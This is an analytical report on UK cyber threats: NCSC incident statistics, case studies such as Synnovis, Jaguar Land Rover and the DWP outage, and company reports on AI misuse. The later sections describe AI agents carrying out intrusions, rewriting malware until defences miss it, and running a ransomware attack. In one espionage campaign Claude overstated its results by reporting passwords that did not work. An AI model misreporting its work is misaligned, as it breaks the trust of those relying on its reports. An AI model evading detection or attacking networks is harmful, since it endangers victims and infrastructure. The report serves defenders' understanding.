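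Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) gives the period as five months instead of a year, perhaps because somebody read "the year to May" as January to May. The mistake makes the rate of attack appear 2.4 times as high. The headline also attributes all 200 incidents to hostile states, although Horne's percentage implies about 150.

Infrastructure seems to take up much of the NCSC's time. If incidents were spread evenly through each reporting year, the agency supported about 360 in the twelve months to May 2026. More than half of these would have affected CNI and its suppliers, if Horne's "managed" means the same as the Review's "supported".

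A similar estimate suggests that many of these cases were fairly minor. The Review's count implies that at most about 130 nationally significant incidents occurred in those twelve months. Even if all of them had hit infrastructure, roughly 70 of Horne's 200 cases would have ranked in Category 4 or below. These might have been intrusions that defenders caught early, or attacks on small suppliers that never threatened a service.

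Four incidents a week comes to 208 a year, which is close to "more than 200". The similarity could be a coincidence, but it is equally possible that Horne was describing largely the same cases in April and June, first as nationally significant and then as affecting infrastructure. If so, the Review's figure of 80 uses a much narrower definition than the one he was using in the spring.

The share linked to states is also difficult to track over time. In its 2025 Review, the NCSC attributed a substantial proportion of its incidents to "advanced persistent threat" actors, a term that National Technology News says covers both state hackers and highly capable criminals. The 2026 figures refer to states alone, but Horne's phrase "directly or indirectly" in April could also include criminals whom a government hires or tolerates. The direction of change is probably real, given that Horne himself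 drew attention to it, but there is no consistent series of figures to confirm it.

The quarter of incidents with no known link to a state matters most for the ransomware forecast, but the NCSC has not said how many of these incidents were ransomware attacks, or how many affected infrastructure operators and how many affected their suppliers.

### How attackers got in

The Review draws lessons about the country's resilience from the 337 incidents in a chapter of its own, NCSC's *7 things we learned* (2026). Coverage of the launch paid less attention to the list of seven than to the way attacks began. At large organisations, Constantin reports, 88% of incidents started in one of four ways:

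- Exploiting a public-facing application. The attacker uses a flaw in something that anyone on the internet can reach, such as a customer portal.
- Phishing. A member of staff opens a malicious attachment or types a password into a fake login page.
- Misuse of valid accounts. The attacker logs in with a real name and password, often stolen or bought from another criminal.
- Exploiting remote services. The attacker comes in through the systems that let staff or contractors connect from elsewhere.

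None of these is new, and each has a well-known defence. Installing security updates promptly closes many of the flaws, and a second login step, such as a code from an app, makes a stolen password much less useful. Martin reported that even state-linked hackers often used the same weaknesses.

The figure applies to large organisations, and the mix may differ at a small supplier with no security staff. It also depends on investigators reconstructing the first step of each attack, which is difficult if the attacker has deleted the logs or the victim never kept any. Some of the other 12% may be cases where investigators could not do this.

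More importantly, the 88% figure is based on the opening an attacker used, not on how the attacker found it. A phishing email counts as phishing whether a person or a language model wrote it. An attack on a customer portal is counted in much the same way whether a hacker spent a week on the exploit or an AI agent produced it in ten minutes. The figure is compatible with AI having played a part in most of these incidents or in almost none.

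If AI is making flaws easier to exploit, as the NCSC expects, attacks on public-facing applications and remote services should grow faster than attacks that use stolen passwords. A combined percentage for one year cannot show whether this is happening. Annual figures for each route would give outsiders one of the few direct tests of the agency's reasoning.

### Ten years of threat

The NCSC's *Understanding the threat* (2026) describes the agency's first decade as "a story of both remarkable continuity and change". The continuity is clearest in the attackers' methods.

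Who the NCSC worries about has changed more. Constantin reports that the Review describes China as the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge to the UK and Russia as the most audacious threat today, and that it cites groups linked to Iran as proof that cyber operations can cause indiscriminate disruption on a large scale. Horne had gone further in April, calling China "a peer competitor in cyberspace", according to The Record, a striking admission from the head of part of GCHQ. He said that Russia was using tactics it had developed in Ukraine to target other countries it considers hostile, and that Iran was using cyber operations against people in Britain whom it sees as a threat to the regime.

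The incident figures add little to this history. The only long series is the count of highly significant incidents, which rose from 1 to 18 in the three years to 2025. The direction is clear, but the counts are so small that a few cases could change the trend, and some of the growth could come from triage staff handling more incidents or rating them more severely. The rise also began before criminals had much help from AI. Language models probably did not drive the increase from 1 to 4 between 2022 and 2023, so a further rise after 2026 would not by itself be a sign of AI involvement.

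Ten years of similar break-ins give some support to Horne's complaint about long-neglected weaknesses. But they also show that attackers have succeeded without AI, and many may see little reason to change their methods.

### Attacks that nobody reports

The 1,831 reports are a tiny fraction of all attacks. In the government's annual survey of cyber breaches, 43% of businesses and 69% of large ones had noticed a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, according to ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack confirms UK survey* (2026). The UK has more than a million businesses with employees, so hundreds of thousands of them must have had an incident. Most were phishing attempts that would never interest the NCSC. But the survey probably misses many cases because it covers only what organisations detected and were willing to admit, as NCC Group's *UK Cyber Security Breaches Survey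 2025/2026 shows persistent risk* points out.

ICAEW describes the overall prevalence as fairly steady. This is mild evidence that attacks did not drop as sharply as the fall from 204 to 80, though a survey dominated by phishing provides little information about the few dozen worst cases.

The NCSC also detects possible attacks through its free Early Warning service, which does not depend on victims coming forward. UK organisations register their internet addresses and domain names, and the NCSC checks these against its own and its partners' data on malicious activity. It alerts them if, for example, one of their computers contacts a server that criminals control. In the NCSC's tenth year, the service alerted 8,500 organisations to a suspected compromise, about 25 times the number of incidents in which the NCSC gave support.

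However, an alert is not a confirmed break-in. Some will have turned out to be harmless, and others will have led to a quick repair. The number of alerts also grows when more organisations sign up or the NCSC obtains better data, so the figure could rise next year even if the threat does not.

Changes in behaviour affect the other totals in the same way. A widely reported attack on a well-known company might prompt nervous boards to report incidents they would once have kept quiet, and a new legal duty to report would quickly raise the count. The NCSC's own plans could lower it. In November 2026 the agency announced CORNERSTONE, a multi-year project in which companies will deliver some of its services. If this came to include help for victims, fewer incidents would need the NCSC's support, even if the number of attacks had not fallen.

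### Whether AI was involved

The totals for the year to August 2026 do not list attacks that involved AI separately. This is partly for lack of evidence, because responders concentrate on removing the intruder and restoring the victim's systems, and who or what wrote the malicious code seldom affects that work. Any count of AI-enabled incidents would also be a minimum, since it would include only cases where the attacker left traces of using AI.

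AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little human direction, may be easier to recognise. The NCSC was describing incidents involving them within three months of the end of the Review's year. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), a weekly newsletter by the agency's chief technology officer, quotes an NCSC blog post on attacks in which agents searched many organisations' internet-facing systems for weaknesses and tried to exploit them in quick succession. Some services went down. In other cases the agents gained a foothold from which they or human attackers could continue.

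The post adds that the agents used common tools and that none of the weaknesses was new. The attacks differed in their speed, persistence and low cost. The NCSC attributed the low cost to cheap, capable open models and to illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Whitehouse wrote that agentic activity was "driving the tempo" of operations that week.

The quoted passage supports Horne's argument much better than anything in the annual totals, because it comes from real incidents and matches the mechanism he described. It still falls short of the 2028 forecast, because it mentions neither ransomware nor critical infrastructure, and an agent that attacks a network from outside is not necessarily malware.

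Campaigns run by AI agents will make the NCSC's method of counting incidents more important. An agent that attacks two hundred organisations in an afternoon might produce two hundred reports, a dozen break-ins and one incident serious enough for Category 3. The NCSC's figures could show an unprecedented rise or nothing unusual, depending on which of these it chose to publish.

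## Attacks on infrastructure and essential services, case by case

Accounts of individual attacks include details missing from the NCSC's yearly totals, such as who was responsible, what the attack cost and whether AI played a part. Ministers have blamed AI for one of the five attacks below, the November 2026 attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, but have published no evidence. Investigators suspected that AI had written part of the malware used in Poland. None of the five is known to match the NCSC's forecast of a ransomware attack on UK infrastructure using AI-powered malware.

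| Target | Date | Attacker | Main effect | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synnovis, an NHS pathology supplier | June 2024 | Qilin, a criminal gang | Hospitals postponed thousands of appointments | None known |
| Jaguar Land Rover | August 2025 | A hacking group claimed it | Factories stopped for about five weeks | None known |
| Polish energy sites | December 2025 | Russia's FSB, according to the UK and EU | Damaged control equipment, no blackout | Suspected in one piece of malware |
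| Supermarket refrigeration in Europe | October 2026 | Not named | Fridges warmed up | None known |
| Department for Work and Pensions | November 2026 | Not named | Online services down for six days or more | Asserted by ministers |

### Synnovis, 2024

Synnovis tests blood and other samples for hospitals and GP surgeries in south-east London. It is a partnership between the company Synlab and two NHS trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas'. On 3 June 2024, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang called Qilin locked Synnovis's computers. The gang later published stolen patient data. Synnovis has not given a full public account of how the gang got in.

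The two trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. Hospitals could not match donated blood to patients as quickly as usual, so they used more type O, which most people can safely receive, and the NHS appealed for donors. A year later King's College Hospital said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. Synnovis estimated its own costs at £32.7 million, more than seven times its profit in the previous year.

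No public evidence suggests that the gang used AI. Ordinary ransomware was enough to disrupt several hospitals at once, and the gang didn't have to break into the hospitals' own systems.

### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

Attackers broke into the networks of Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest carmaker, at the end of August 2025. The company shut down its systems to contain the attack, and its British factories built no cars for about five weeks. Hackers calling themselves Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility online. JLR has not confirmed who did it, how they got in or whether they used ransomware, and there is no public evidence that AI was involved.

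JLR reported direct costs of about £196 million, according to Constantin. That figure excludes the losses of its suppliers, many of them small firms that suddenly had no orders. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that estimates the damage from major incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Constantin also cites a government research estimate that malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations £14.7 billion a year. The two estimates use different methods, but if both are roughly right, this one attack cost about 13% as much as all the attacks in a normal year.

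The NCSC also said that the attack contributed to the UK's growth of only 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025. It did, but the effect was small. The Office for National Statistics calculated that the fall in car production took 0.17 percentage points off the economy's output in September. Spread over the quarter's three months, that is about 0.06 points. Without the attack, growth would still have been only 0.1% or 0.2% after rounding.

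Car manufacturing is not a CNI sector, so a repeat of the attack with AI-powered ransomware would not fulfil the NCSC's forecast, even if it caused more economic damage than an attack that would.

### The Polish energy grid, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers tried to disrupt Poland's energy supply. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, found that they had attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant, and a manufacturing company.

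The UK and EU blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, according to Constantin's report on a case study in the NCSC's Annual Review. The security company ESET had earlier linked the malware to Sandworm, a group within Russia's military intelligence agency. Both attributions point to the Russian state, but to different agencies, which shows how hard it is to identify an attacker even when experts can examine the malware.

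The attackers got in through fairly ordinary weaknesses. Internet-facing security devices let people log in without a second verification step, and some of the control equipment still had its factory-set password. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged equipment that grid companies use to monitor and control the sites remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked malware that would have erased the computers' data.

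ABC News reported that 500,000 people could have lost electricity in winter if the attack had worked. CERT Polska gave nearly the same number for the plant's heating customers, so the two figures may come from the same source. There is no comparable public figure for the harm the attack actually did.

This case has the most specific technical evidence of AI use. CERT Polska suspected that the attackers had used a language model to write the core of a program that wiped files at the manufacturing company. It did not suggest the same about the malware at the energy sites. Such suspicions usually rest on the style of the code, which is not conclusive evidence.

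The case suggests that the NCSC's forecast might require little AI. If "AI-powered malware" is read broadly, a gang that used AI to the same extent in ransomware against a British power company would have fulfilled the forecast. The program in this case was not ransomware, because it wiped files and the owner could not pay to get them back.

### Supermarket refrigeration, October 2026

On 12 October 2026 a cyberattack hit the refrigeration systems of several French supermarkets. It was part of a wider series of hacks on software that supermarkets use across Europe, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). In the same report, some British meat suppliers said their fridges had heated up overnight.

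The attack targeted refrigeration controls, which are operational technology. Unlike a typical attack on an office network, it could do damage without stealing or locking any data. In England, shops must generally keep chilled food at 8°C or below, so a few warm hours at night can force them to throw away stock that still looks good, even if the software is later restored.

Ingham (2026) reports in *NCSC head warns AI is exposing years of underinvestment in technology* that Horne said his staff worked through the night to alert British companies. Ingham adds that tens of thousands of UK fridges were secured from hackers after the attack. Securing such equipment usually means installing an update, changing a password or disconnecting it from the internet.

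The size of that operation is more worrying than the damage in France. Tens of thousands of British fridges needed protection from a type of attack that had already worked elsewhere, and their owners had presumably not noticed the danger. The operation also supports Horne's argument that defenders can do a lot with simple measures once they know where the weak equipment is. Some British businesses were still hit, including the meat suppliers whose fridges warmed up.

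Neither ABC News nor Ingham names an attacker, gives a total cost or attributes the hacks to AI. Horne cited the French attack because it illustrates how easily hostile actors could exploit civilian infrastructure, but it is not evidence for the AI part of his warning.

### The Department for Work and Pensions, November 2026

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, spends more than any other UK government department. Late on Thursday 26 November 2026, it detected suspicious activity in its systems. By Friday it had shut down several online services, including those for pensions, Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit) and Personal Independence Payment (a disability benefit). Tell Us Once, which lets bereaved families report a death to several public bodies at once, also went down, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*,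 a digest of news coverage.

The department at first called the event a cyber incident. On Saturday it confirmed that the attack was deliberate and described it as "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems", as quoted by ABC News. That wording leaves open whether the attackers got in. In a later written answer, *Department for Work and Pensions* (UK Parliament, 2026), the minister Lilian Greenwood referred to suspicious activity "within our systems", which suggests that they did.

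No group had claimed the attack by 29 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *DWP Confirms It Was a Cyber-Attack as the Benefits Portal Stays Dark* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian. On 2 December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was unknown whether a state was responsible. The government has not disclosed how the attackers got in.

The department switched the services off itself. Greenwood said staff had followed "well-rehearsed plans" to protect the public and reduce the risk to personal data. Some internal systems came back on Friday, and the Universal Credit website returned on 2 December, six days after the attack. Pensions and Personal Independence Payment were still offline that day. According to Peters (2026), in *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*, the department warned that access to Universal Credit could be intermittent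 at first, but promised nobody would lose money because of things they could not do during the outage.

Payments continued throughout. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026) puts them at about 2.5 million a day and reports that 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants could not reach their online accounts. Losing access was an inconvenience for most claimants, but self-employed people have to report their earnings every month so that the department can calculate their payments. They had to go to a jobcentre or phone a case manager instead. The department moved extra staff to its phone lines, though reports of the number range from 600 to 1,400. Criminals also exploited the confusion by sending claimants scam texts.

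On 3 December Greenwood told an MP that the DWP had not estimated the cost, in another answer that UK Parliament published as *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The department said it had no evidence that anyone had lost personal data, although some of the affected systems held it. In its notice of 29 November, it said it was still investigating whether the attackers had seen or taken any information. Investigators may need weeks to establish what an intruder copied, so an early lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

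### What ministers said about AI

The claim that AI was involved comes from statements on 30 November, four days after the attack. According to *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave both a stronger and a weaker version of the claim in one answer to a committee of MPs.

| Speaker | Wording |
|---|---|
| Burnham, at first | The speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" an attack enabled by AI tools |
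| Burnham, later in the same answer | "We are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack" |
| Downing Street | The speed and nature of the attack "suggested" it |
| Pat McFadden, Work and Pensions Secretary | "We believe" that AI tools enabled it |

Every statement except Burnham's second presents AI involvement as an inference, and none of those uses a term from the probability yardstick. The government has not said which agency made the assessment. It also has not said whether AI helped human hackers or AI agents carried out the attack largely by themselves, which would be much more serious.

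The stated evidence is the speed and nature of the activity. Speed alone is weak evidence, because attackers have used automated tools for decades, and a simple script can try thousands of passwords a minute without AI. The nature of the activity could be stronger evidence. If an intruder ran into an obstacle, tried several sensible alternatives within seconds and kept this up all night, an AI agent would be a good explanation. The government may have seen activity like that in the DWP's logs, but it has not said so.

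To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose investigators initially put the chance that the attackers had used AI at 50%, and that activity this fast occurs in 80% of AI-enabled attacks and 40% of others. Seeing such activity would raise the probability of AI involvement to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or about 67%. That is "likely" on the yardstick, which is consistent with what Downing Street said but is not confirmation. To reach 95%, where "almost certain" begins, from the same starting point, the activity would have to be 19 times as common in AI-enabled attacks as in others.

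The investigators had some reason to suspect AI from the start. Martin reports that shortly before the attack, the NCSC had said it was observing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, none of which used new kinds of weakness. But expecting AI can also lead people to see it in an attack that a fast conventional tool would explain equally well.

Canada's government made a similar claim on the same day. According to KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks*, an IT company's summary of official statements and reports in The Register, Canadian officials detected unauthorised activity on 25 November, one day before the DWP did, and took a system for export and import permits offline until 28 November. They said the activity "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools, which is more cautious than Burnham's second statement. Canada also published no technical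 evidence.

The timing could mean the same attackers hit both countries, but neither government has said so. The two claims may also not be independent, because Britain and Canada share intelligence and both statements could be based on one agency's analysis.

McFadden declined to promise full disclosure of the attack's scope, origin and cost, saying that too much detail could help future attackers. That is a good reason not to describe an unrepaired flaw, but it hardly applies to whether the attackers used an AI agent. Ministers also stood to gain from calling the attack "AI-enabled". This makes it sound harder to prevent than one that used an old weakness, and Burnham told the same committee that he would use the UK's G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI. AI involvement is still plausible, perhaps even probable, but the public has to take it on trust.

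### Whether the attack fulfils either forecast

The DWP attack may turn out to match the NCSC's June judgement about the use of AI against known flaws in legacy critical national infrastructure technology, but it does not match the November judgement about ransomware, based on what the government has disclosed.

| Condition | Which forecast | The DWP attack |
|---|---|---|
| The target is CNI | Both | Probably |
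| The attackers used AI | June | Ministers say so |
| They used it against a known flaw | June | Not disclosed |
| The flaw was in legacy technology | June | Not disclosed |
| They used AI-powered malware | November | Not disclosed |
| It was a ransomware attack | November | No public sign |

Government is a CNI sector, but not every part of it counts as critical. The system that pays pensions and benefits to millions of people surely qualifies. A website for managing a claim is a weaker case, since the department kept paying people for days without it. If the attackers reached only the website and its supporting systems, officials could reasonably disagree about whether this was an attack on CNI.

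Whether the attack met the other conditions of the June judgement depends on how the attackers got in. The NCSC had said that recent AI-assisted attacks used no novel weaknesses, which makes a known flaw more likely, but it was speaking generally and before this attack. The attackers could also have logged in with a stolen password and might not have needed a software flaw.

The government has not mentioned a ransom demand or locked files. The DWP itself switched off the websites that stayed down for days, although such long outages are typical of ransomware attacks. The quick return of some internal systems and the uninterrupted payments also suggest that the attackers did not lock the department's main computers.

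This does not completely rule out ransomware. Gangs often spend days inside a network before they lock anything, so the department might have interrupted an attack early. Victims also sometimes keep a ransom demand secret. If investigators later found ransomware that AI had helped to write, the NCSC's forecast would have come true within a month of its publication, provided the agency counts an interrupted attack.

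### How damage spreads, and what AI added

These attacks show that a cyberattack can harm people who have never heard of the organisation it hits. The harm spread differently in each case. Synnovis was a single supplier to many hospitals, so its failure disrupted them too. JLR's suppliers lost their main customer for weeks, even if their own computers were working. The businesses hit in the refrigeration attack had little in common apart from their software.

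The defenders' response can also cause much of the disruption, as it did at JLR and the DWP. Shutting systems down was probably right in both cases, because an intruder with more time could have done more damage. But an attacker can therefore close a public service for days by doing just enough to frighten the people who run it. If AI makes intrusions faster, managers will have less time to judge how serious one is and may shut down more often as a precaution.

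The attacks in Poland and on the DWP show why it helps to limit that spread. The Polish farms could generate electricity without their remote connection and the DWP could pay people without its website, and neither protection depended on recognising that an attack used AI.

Five cases cannot show how often such attacks happen. They are well known because they were unusually harmful or alarming, and the NCSC handled hundreds of nationally significant incidents in the same two and a half years. The appearance of AI in the later cases does not prove a trend either. Few investigators had much reason to look for AI in 2024, but by late 2026 officials and journalists were asking about it after every major attack. More attacks would therefore have been labelled "AI-enabled" even if attackers had not changed their methods.

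Working out what AI added is even harder. Investigators would need to know how long an attack took, how many people it needed and whether the same people could have done it without AI. No government has published this information for any of the five attacks. In Poland, CERT Polska found signs of AI in the code, but the suspected contribution was a short program that overwrites files, which a competent programmer could have written in an afternoon.

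## Threat reports on how states and criminals use AI

Since 2025, AI companies and security firms have published accounts of spies and criminals using AI to carry out much of an attack. The case closest to the NCSC's forecast is from July 2026, in which an AI agent encrypted a victim's database for ransom. No published case is known to involve AI-powered ransomware at a UK infrastructure operator. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI or protection against hackers. But these companies often explain why they think AI was involved, which governments seldom do.

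### The NCSC's view of China, Russia, Iran and criminals

The NCSC is most worried about China. According to The Straits Times, Horne said at the launch that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against the UK's critical national infrastructure and other strategic targets, and is the state best positioned to do so. "Highly likely" refers to China's intent rather than the chance of an attack, since a government might want the ability to cut off another country's electricity in a war and never use it. "Best positioned" only ranks China against other states, and could be true even if no state could yet use AI effectively for this purpose.

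Horne had said in April that China's military and intelligence agencies show an "eye-watering level of sophistication". The Record's report on that speech mentions leaked Chinese technical documents about efforts to build AI systems that can move through defended networks undetected. Those efforts may not have produced a working system yet.

ABC News reported that Horne said Russia, which the Review calls the "most audacious" threat, deliberately keeps its cyber campaigns below the threshold of armed conflict, which means they do harm without provoking a military response. He also said Russia was making sustained attempts to get into UK military networks, and that Iran attacks both the UK and individual opponents of the regime. Moscow, Beijing and Tehran have repeatedly denied similar accusations.

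The NCSC's forecast that such states will routinely use AI by 2028 is cautious, because they only need to continue what they have started. Google (2025) had already observed state-backed hackers from China, Iran and North Korea trying to use its AI at several stages of their operations, and later reports describe Russian groups doing the same.

The NCSC expects AI to help criminals carry out ransomware attacks, exploit flaws and deceive staff more efficiently and more often, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks*.

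### Where AI helps in an attack

An attack on an organisation usually has several stages, and companies have reported attackers using AI in all of them.

| Stage | What the attacker has to do | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Learn who works at the target and what systems it has | Mapping its finance, security and personnel staff |
| Deception | Persuade someone to open a file or give up a password | Writing messages to suit a particular person |
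| Finding flaws | Discover a weakness and a way to use it | Searching software for mistakes and testing exploits |
| Writing code | Build malware that security products miss | Writing the code and changing it after detection |
| Moving through the network | Make sense of an unfamiliar system | Choosing and carrying out the next step |
| Sorting stolen data | Find the files that are worth money | Picking out valuable records and setting the ransom |

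Attackers most often use AI as other people do, to look things up and solve technical problems, according to the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) from Google Threat Intelligence Group, the Google team that tracks hackers. In one case, someone asked a model to identify the exact make of computer that a valuable target used.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware or other tools for attacks. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and banned, so this percentage does not show how common the practice is among criminals in general.

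The NCSC predicted in January 2024 that AI would almost certainly make attacks on the UK more harmful by speeding up the analysis of stolen data. A gang that steals a terabyte of files may not know what is in them, and people would take months to read them all. If the gang can quickly find the company's accounts and most embarrassing emails, it can demand more money while the company is still working out what it has lost.

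### Espionage with AI agents

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and approved a few important steps. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes overstated its results, for example by reporting passwords that did not work.

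Less than a year later, Anthropic had seen spies, criminals and a lone activist working in much the same way. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

One of the operators was a Russian speaker whose activity matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A person still decided whom to attack, but AI agents checked whether security products detected the malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer did. The operator stole the software for a drone's vision system, emails from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency.

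Another operation involved Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha. The group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations around the world. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, meaning flaws with no available fix, in one month. Anthropic called the operation espionage but did not attribute it to a state agency, and said all of the group's hands-on intrusions were against victims in China. The case is therefore poor evidence of a Chinese state threat to British infrastructure, but it suggests that finding new flaws no longer takes a large team.

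### Extortion and ransomware

Criminals were using AI agents by the summer of 2025. Anthropic (2025) described one who used Claude Code to steal data and extort victims, with demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* reports at least 17 victims, in healthcare, government, emergency services and religious institutions. The first three are CNI sectors in Britain. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), the criminal had Claude choose which data to take and work out from stolen financial records how much each victim could pay.

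That criminal threatened to publish the data and did not lock anyone's files. But Anthropic also described a UK-based seller who used Claude to develop ransomware and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. This was AI-powered malware in the broad sense, and it was on sale more than a year before the NCSC's forecast.

The largest criminal operation in Anthropic's 2026 report involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

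Some of the affiliates' victims ran important services. The affiliates reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. At an energy company, according to Anthropic, they claimed they could remotely control the current in electric car chargers in customers' homes. If the claim was true, a group that mainly wanted money had gained some control over physical equipment.

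Most of these intrusions began with stolen credentials, so a similar attack on a British water company might involve no malware and fall outside the NCSC's forecast.

#### JadePuffer

In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig described what it considered the first ransomware attack carried out from start to finish by an AI agent. It named the attacker JadePuffer. The agent got in through a known flaw in a tool for building AI apps, gathered credentials, moved to a production database and encrypted 1,342 items in it. When a login failed, the agent diagnosed the problem in 31 seconds, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026).

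People were more involved in the operation than The Next Web's phrase "no human at the keyboard" suggests. Michael Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, told CyberScoop that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers. The agent also used a powerful database password that it hadn't found on the victim's systems, so somebody had probably stolen it earlier. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026), which covers a report by the security company NCC Group, has a more accurate headline.

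The agent also failed to save the decryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. This kind of mistake can hurt a gang's income, since victims pay only if they expect to get their files back. An attack like this on a hospital or a power company would be worse than ordinary ransomware, because backups would be the only way to recover.

Sysdig did not name the victim and found no link to a known ransomware group or a state, so the case doesn't show that established gangs have adopted such agents. It is unclear whether the NCSC would count an agent like this as "AI-powered malware", although it would be odd to exclude a ransomware attack that AI had largely carried out.

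ZeroFox's *AI Ransomware Toolkit Automates Operations* (2026) summarises research by the security firm Sophos into a criminal who used several AI agents, each with a separate role, to develop a ransomware toolkit. The finished software selects each action from a predefined set, so it apparently does not need an AI model during an attack.

### Malware that consults an AI model

Malware that is "AI-powered" in this stricter sense is already in use outside laboratories. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers had begun "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". One example was PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian military hackers used in Ukraine. It prompted a model to write the commands for finding and copying files.

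Google's own summary, published the same day, makes the weaker claim that attackers were "experimenting". Each description fits some of the programs. Google called PROMPTFLUX, which uses a model to rewrite its own code, experimental, but PROMPTSTEAL had real victims.

By May 2026 Google had examined PROMPTSPY, Android malware discovered by the security company ESET. The malware sends a description of the phone's screen to one of Google's Gemini models, which returns instructions on where to tap or swipe. This lets it operate apps whose layout its author has never seen. But it also depends on access to the model, which the provider can cut off. Google said it had disabled the attacker's accounts and other assets.

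None of these programs is ransomware, and a gang might gain little by adding a model to ransomware. Locking files is a simple, repetitive job that ordinary code does quickly, and a connection to an AI service gives defenders something to notice. AI is more useful earlier in an attack, when the attacker is looking for a way through an unfamiliar network. This is a reason to think the narrow version of the NCSC's forecast is less likely than the broad one.

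Google also reported two pieces of malware, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that suspected Russian hackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Both were padded with harmless AI-generated code to hide their purpose. LONGSTREAM, for example, contained 32 checks of whether the computer was on daylight saving time. Neither finished program needed to contact an AI model.

Google said it had high confidence that criminals had used AI to find a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and write an exploit for it. The flaw let an intruder with a valid password skip the second login step in a widely used administration tool. The exploit code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which a human criminal would have little reason to include. The criminals had planned to use the exploit against many targets, but Google alerted the software's maker, which may have stopped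 them.

### Who gains more from a "force multiplier"

The NCSC said in the Review that AI is "almost certain" to act as a force multiplier, as Constantin reported. This is a military term for something that lets the same people achieve more, such as a radio that helps a small patrol call in artillery. Taken literally, it implies that skilled attackers gain most, because multiplying a large number adds more than multiplying a small one. But AI could also enable attacks by people who previously could not carry them out.

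The table compares the two effects. The figures are invented and give successful intrusions per month.

| Attacker | Without AI | If AI multiplies results by five | If AI raises everyone to at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert team | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Ordinary gang | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Novice | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If AI multiplies attackers' existing skill, the most dangerous groups become much more productive and novices remain harmless. If it instead raises the minimum skill level, experts gain nothing, but the number of capable attackers grows, perhaps enormously, because novices far outnumber experts.

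In 2024 the NCSC expected novice attackers to gain most from AI. But in May 2025 it wrote that only highly capable states would soon be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open models.

Anthropic now puts more weight on how AI makes less skilled attackers more capable. Its 2026 report states that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and its best example is a French-speaking activist who worked alone. The activist used stolen access to AI services to target 42 organisations connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform alone, including people's political opinions.

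However, some of the attackers in these cases already had experience. One of the Changsha students had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. Midnight Blizzard was a formidable group before it had AI. Anthropic concluded from its study of banned accounts that "orchestration", meaning how well someone organises AI tools into a working operation, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, rather than technical skill. Orchestration is also a skill, although people can probably learn it faster than exploit writing.

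Ordinary gangs matter most to the ransomware forecast. They already know how to choose victims, negotiate and launder money, tasks that people still mostly do even when attackers use AI agents. These gangs often have too few skilled hackers, and AI can now do part of the hacking.

If capable attackers become more common, investigators will find it harder to identify them. Analysts have long treated a complex, patient intrusion as a hint that a state was responsible, but Anthropic warned that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. The NCSC links roughly 75% of infrastructure incidents to states, and some of those attributions could rest on such hints, though the NCSC has intelligence that private companies lack.

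### Objections to the companies' reports

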